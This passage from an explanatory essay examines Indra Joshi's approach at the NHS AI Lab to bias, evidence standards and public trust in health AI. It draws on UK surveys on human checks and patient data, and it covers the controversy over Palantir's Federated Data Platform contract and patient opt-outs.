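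Joshi's prepared statement about the October 2021 awards was more realistic. NHS England quoted her as saying there was a responsibility to make sure that AI technologies "don't exacerbate existing health inequalities". To test that, researchers have to compare a product with current care, which is also unequal. In two London screening programmes, human graders correctly referred 99.4% of the most serious cases in patients under 30 but only 91.7% in patients aged 75 and over, so a product with the same gap would not have worsened that inequality.

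### Whether better data would be enough

Some of the people behind the data standards doubt that better data can remove bias. Laws and Cockburn call removing all bias from health data "an impossible task". Joseph Alderman told the University of Birmingham that even perfect data collection would leave problems, because accurate data can reflect inequality in society.

O'Brien and colleagues' report gives a British example, a 2014 survey in which Black men had the most severe mental health symptoms on average but were the least likely to receive treatment. A model trained on complete and accurate treatment records could still learn that Black men needed less treatment. Faulty measurement causes a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues also cite a 2020 study which found that pulse oximeters, devices that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, picked up low oxygen more readily in White patients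 than in Black patients. Collecting more readings from Black patients would only add readings with the same error.

The usual reply is that better data at least make the gaps visible. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (2026) argues that people who build data sets can't always remove the causes of bias but can document them, so that developers can judge whether the data suit their purpose. Seeing a gap can also lead to improvements. Once researchers found the bias in the American cost algorithm, it was possible to reduce it by changing what the algorithm predicted.

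But representative data alone would not have exposed that bias, because the algorithm could have predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. Researchers had to compare its scores with how ill the patients were. Validation data therefore need a measure of illness that doesn't depend on how much care people received. The eye-screening study used the judgement of trained graders, which is far better than cost but would not reveal disease that the graders tended to miss in one group.

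Joshi was right to ask for representative data, since without them nobody could have seen the gaps in the eye-screening results. But she offered less on inequality in care itself. Alderman thinks that people who work on AI can flag such inequality, but that policymakers and those who control budgets have to deal with it. Joshi allowed for this in her point about funding, but apart from the research competition, her remedies were mostly for people who build and test AI.

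## How she thought staff and the public would come to trust health AI

Joshi wanted evidence standards and checks for bias partly to keep patients safe, but she also thought they would lead people to trust the products. She explained how in an answer to Katherine Ward, who asked her on Clinical Grade what it takes to bring a product into use across the NHS.

### From a well-built product to routine care

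In *AI-Powered Healthcare*, Joshi started with trust, which she said "quite often comes from making sure it's been built in the right way". The developer has to show evidence and meet the standards of regulators and industry. It also has to develop the algorithm ethically, which for Joshi meant using the right amount of good data and avoiding bias. The product then has to reach the people and places that need it and become a lasting part of routine care and NHS spending.

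This reasoning fits commissioners best. Joshi hoped the AI Award would help them "feel more confident" about using a product. A commissioner can read an evaluation and compare it with NICE's standards. Patients will rarely do that, so they have to trust their doctor or the NHS to have done it.

Joshi also thought people come to trust a product by using it. With remote monitoring, patients have to believe that the device works and that they don't need to see a person for that task. She said they were starting to believe this because "it does work and it is doing what we thought it would do". But people are reluctant to use something they don't yet trust. She said the pandemic had helped overcome this reluctance, because everyone suddenly had the same problem and was more willing to accept technology.

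She told the European Medical Journal that it was "central to building trust" for the people an AI tool affects to understand why the NHS is using it. This requires less knowledge than understanding how the tool works. A radiologist can explain that software measures lung nodules to save time without knowing how it finds their edges. Joshi wanted clear communication about risks as well as benefits, but she did not specify who should teach clinicians and patients. She pointed only to Health Education England, then the NHS's training body, which was working on the recommendations of the Topol Review. That 2019 report covered how to prepare staff for digital technology.

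Hype made that communication harder. In her QCon London abstract, Joshi asked how to "create the narrative amidst this hype" without leaving anyone behind. In 2019 she was careful not to add to the hype, telling the Health Foundation that five years "really isn't that long" and that not much might look different by the end of them. By April 2021 she was promoting the Lab harder. She told Clinical Grade's foreign listeners that "we're not talking about the potential anymore", although most of the independent evaluations of the Award's mature products still had no results a year and a half later.

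### Staff, jobs and working computers

Joshi told the Health Foundation that if a product works and makes staff's jobs easier, "people are usually happy to adopt it". Her examples were mostly dull, repetitive tasks. Radiologists spend a lot of time measuring things on scans, and King's College Hospital already had software that took measurements in pregnancy ultrasounds. In the US, doctors were starting to use voice recognition to write up consultations, so they could attend to the patient instead of typing. The NHS is now rolling out the same kind of tool nationally.

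She thought the NHS was unlikely to replace whole roles with machines because it already had too few people, but that some jobs would change. If software booked the appointments, the booking clerk could help patients find their way through their care, or handle things "when the computer says no". But a shortage of nurses doesn't make a booking clerk's job safe, and the new role would exist only if a manager chose to pay for it. YouGov later surveyed more than 4,000 UK adults and 1,000 NHS staff for the Health Foundation. More staff thought automation would mainly improve their work than thought it would mainly threaten jobs and status, but answers varied by occupation.

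Both the public and the staff in those surveys ranked the loss of human contact as the biggest risk. Joshi responded to that worry by saying the NHS would offer a "digital first" service but not a "digital only" one.

On Clinical Grade, she compared health AI to map apps. She said people don't usually think of these apps as robots, and no longer have to leaf through a street atlas mid-journey. She hoped AI in health care would become just as ordinary and take over the frustrating parts of the job. The comparison suits appointment booking better than diagnosis. A driver soon notices a wrong turn, but a patient whose scan the software wrongly cleared may not find out for years. Daily use is therefore a poorer guide to whether a diagnostic tool can be trusted, and people need the kind of evidence Joshi asked for.

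She also warned that none of this would matter if the NHS's basic technology stayed poor: "if we can't get the fundamentals right we might as well not bother." Staff opinion since then fits her warning. Censuswide polled 2,027 NHS staff between July and October 2025 for the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026). The share who said technology makes care worse had risen from 6% to 19% in a year, while the share who expected AI to improve care had risen from 49% to 57%. Staff seem hopeful about AI but increasingly annoyed with the systems they already have. The foundation warned that new systems can alienate staff who get too little help with them.

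### Whether the public should have a say

Others thought that good products would not be enough. In September 2019, five weeks after the government announced the Lab, Steventon, Deeny and two other Health Foundation analysts responded in a BMJ editorial, *New AI laboratory for the NHS*. They agreed with Joshi that testing products in real settings would give patients and staff confidence. But they also wanted the public to be "proactively engaged in shaping decisions" about data use and privacy protection, and underserved communities to help develop the technology. They complained that there was too little transparency about what data the NHS shared with companies, and noted that some people reject commercial access altogether.

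Natalie Banner had given a reason for involving the public at an event in Bristol in November 2018. She led Understanding Patient Data, an organisation that works on public confidence in the use of health records. According to Taysom's *Event report*, Banner said that nobody studies public attitudes to the introduction of MRI scanners. AI is different because developers build it from large amounts of data, and people care what happens to their data. Her example was care.data, NHS England's plan to bring GP records together in a national database, which it abandoned in 2016 after a backlash. Like Joshi, she worried about hype, which she thought was making people anxious.

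Joshi and Banner were partly talking about different kinds of trust. Someone may trust software to read scans accurately and still object to a company having the scans used to train it. When Joshi described ethical development on Clinical Grade, she mentioned the amount and quality of the data but not who had agreed to its use.

That omission mattered in 2021, while she was running the Lab. The NHS planned to collect GP records for planning and research, and after press coverage more than 1.3 million people opted out in one month. According to Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026), this took England's opt-out rate from 2.77% to 4.97%. Opting out stops the NHS from using a person's confidential records for most purposes beyond their own care. Neither this scheme nor care.data was an AI product, so validation could not have prevented the reaction.

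Joshi did want to hear from the public. In the 2019 interview she said that NHSX was working with the medical royal colleges to find out what staff needed, and should do something similar with patients and charities. She also said that the NHS couldn't "just rely on outside suppliers" and should think about whom it enabled to develop technology. The impact assessment that the Lab later commissioned included a workshop where patients could discuss a project with its developers. In all these plans officials would listen to the public and then decide. The BMJ editorial did not ask for a public veto either, so the remaining disagreement is over whether officials should consult people only about which tools they need, or also about who may use their data and on what terms.

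### What makes people more or less supportive

The 2025 Health Foundation survey supports much of what Joshi said about products. It asked the public which of two aims mattered more when using AI in health care.

| Aim | Chose it | Competing aim | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of evidence that the tools work | 72% | Having the tools quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules and regulations | 71% | Encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
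| A human check of the tool's outputs | 70% | Getting test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
| The greatest possible accuracy | 50% | Being able to explain the tool's results | 50% |
| Always getting advice from a person | 55% | Getting advice as quickly as possible | 45% |

The survey also tested the effect of human checks by telling half the respondents that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that staff were not expected to. Support was much lower without the checks, especially for diagnosis and treatment. Even with them, only 50% would be happy for AI to choose their medicine or treatment, and 35% would not. Joshi had hoped that patients would learn to do without a human for some tasks, but most are not ready to do so for clinical decisions.

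Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes three workshops with 78 people in spring 2026. Participants generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They wanted tools to be monitored continuously once in use, but would accept lighter requirements for administrative tools, much as Joshi and NICE had proposed for low-risk products.

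Her idea that explanation builds trust has less support. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of the public who said they knew at least something about how the NHS uses health data rose from 34% to 39%, but the share who would be happy to have robot-assisted surgery stayed at just over four in ten. In the earlier YouGov surveys, people who had already heard of automation and AI tended to be more positive, but they may have heard of it because they liked technology. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argued that public confidence won't come "from PR campaigns telling people that the technology is safe", which is a fair warning to anyone trying to create a "trusted narrative".

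Support also differs between social groups. In the 2025 survey, only 22% of people in the lowest socioeconomic group, which includes casual workers and people who depend on state benefits, expected AI to improve care, while 28% expected it to make care worse. Joshi hoped technology would narrow health inequalities, but it can't if the people with most to gain avoid it.

Support for AI seems to fall when a question mentions data. In the Health Foundation's survey, 66% of the public supported AI for administrative tasks such as sending letters and planning rotas. But Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a poll of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026, found that only 35% supported AI tools that free up doctors' and nurses' time, the use Joshi recommended most often. The poll listed these tools among plans that involve patient data. The two questions differ in other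 ways, so data may not explain the whole gap, but the result fits Banner's argument.

In the same poll, 89% were comfortable with their own health data being used, but 49% said it depended on the situation. Understanding Patient Data reviewed more than 100 sources to find out what it depends on, and identified four conditions: a clear public benefit, organisations that people trust, visible accountability, and public influence over decisions. Focus groups run by NDORMS, a medical department at Oxford University, also favoured a clear benefit, strong safeguards and meaningful consent.

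The evidence on public influence is the weakest of the four. In a 2020 survey of more than 2,000 people, 74% thought the public should be involved in decisions about NHS data. This shows people want a say, but not that having one makes them more supportive. A review by Understanding Patient Data found few evaluations of what public involvement changes, and it isn't a neutral test of Banner's view because she used to lead the organisation.

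### Palantir and the use of health data

Joshi's next job was with Palantir, an American company at the centre of this argument, whose software combines and analyses data from separate systems. According to Digital Health's *Former NHSX AI director to join US data analytics company Palantir* (2022), Palantir began work on the NHS's COVID-19 Data Store in March 2020 for a fee of £1, and in December that year it won a £23 million contract to continue. When news of Joshi's appointment came out in April 2022, Palantir was competing for a new contract, then valued at £240 million, to build the Federated Data Platform, which connects data held by different NHS organisations.

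Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, told Lovell that the "revolving door" between the NHS and Palantir was very worrying and that the company was not trustworthy. ITPro quoted Barry Mulholland, a former NHS manager, who saw a "clear conflict of interest". Palantir replied that Joshi had helped lead standards and best practice in data and AI governance, and would help its customers improve their operations. The NHS said its contracts bar former employees from lobbying for a new employer for six months. Joshi does not seem to have answered the objections in public, and neither report contains evidence that she worked on the bid or broke the lobbying rule.

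At Palantir she continued to argue for bringing health data together. In Wired's *Palantir’s Plan to Decipher the Mysteries of Long Covid*, she described long COVID as both a medical and a data problem. She had already said on Clinical Grade that the power of AI lay in looking at all of a person's information in one place.

A group of companies led by Palantir won the platform contract in November 2023 (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). As the dispute grew, MPs called for the government to scrap the £330 million deal, and the British Medical Association was among those worried about patient trust, data security and Palantir's military and surveillance work, according to the BMJ's *Palantir*. Louis Mosley, who helps run Palantir's UK business, replied in TechRadar's *'We have no interest in patient data in the UK'* that the platform was meant to link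 a fragmented system. In November 2026 a health minister told MPs that the contract would run until 2029 and that a new tender would start in late 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*).

Understanding Patient Data found that media coverage often focused more on what the choice of supplier stands for than on what the platform does. In its May 2026 poll, a third of respondents remembered stories about Palantir. The stories made little difference to support for using patient data, but 41% of those who remembered them said they were now more likely to opt out or stay opted out, against 29% who said they were not. That is only about 400 people describing their own intentions, but actual opt-outs also spiked in May and June 2026, around prominent stories about Palantir, cybersecurity and digital ID. Reports that someone had offered UK Biobank volunteers' data for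 sale in China had no such effect, perhaps because people could see the value of the research and UK Biobank responded openly.

Opting out takes a patient's records out of much research and planning, but not off Palantir's platform, because NHS England counts the platform's current uses as direct care, which the opt-out doesn't cover. Some groups opt out more than others. In June 2026 the opt-out rate was 6.4% among women and 5.0% among men, and higher in London than in the rest of England. Distrust of a supplier can therefore make health data less representative, and Joshi had counted on representative data to make AI products worth trusting.
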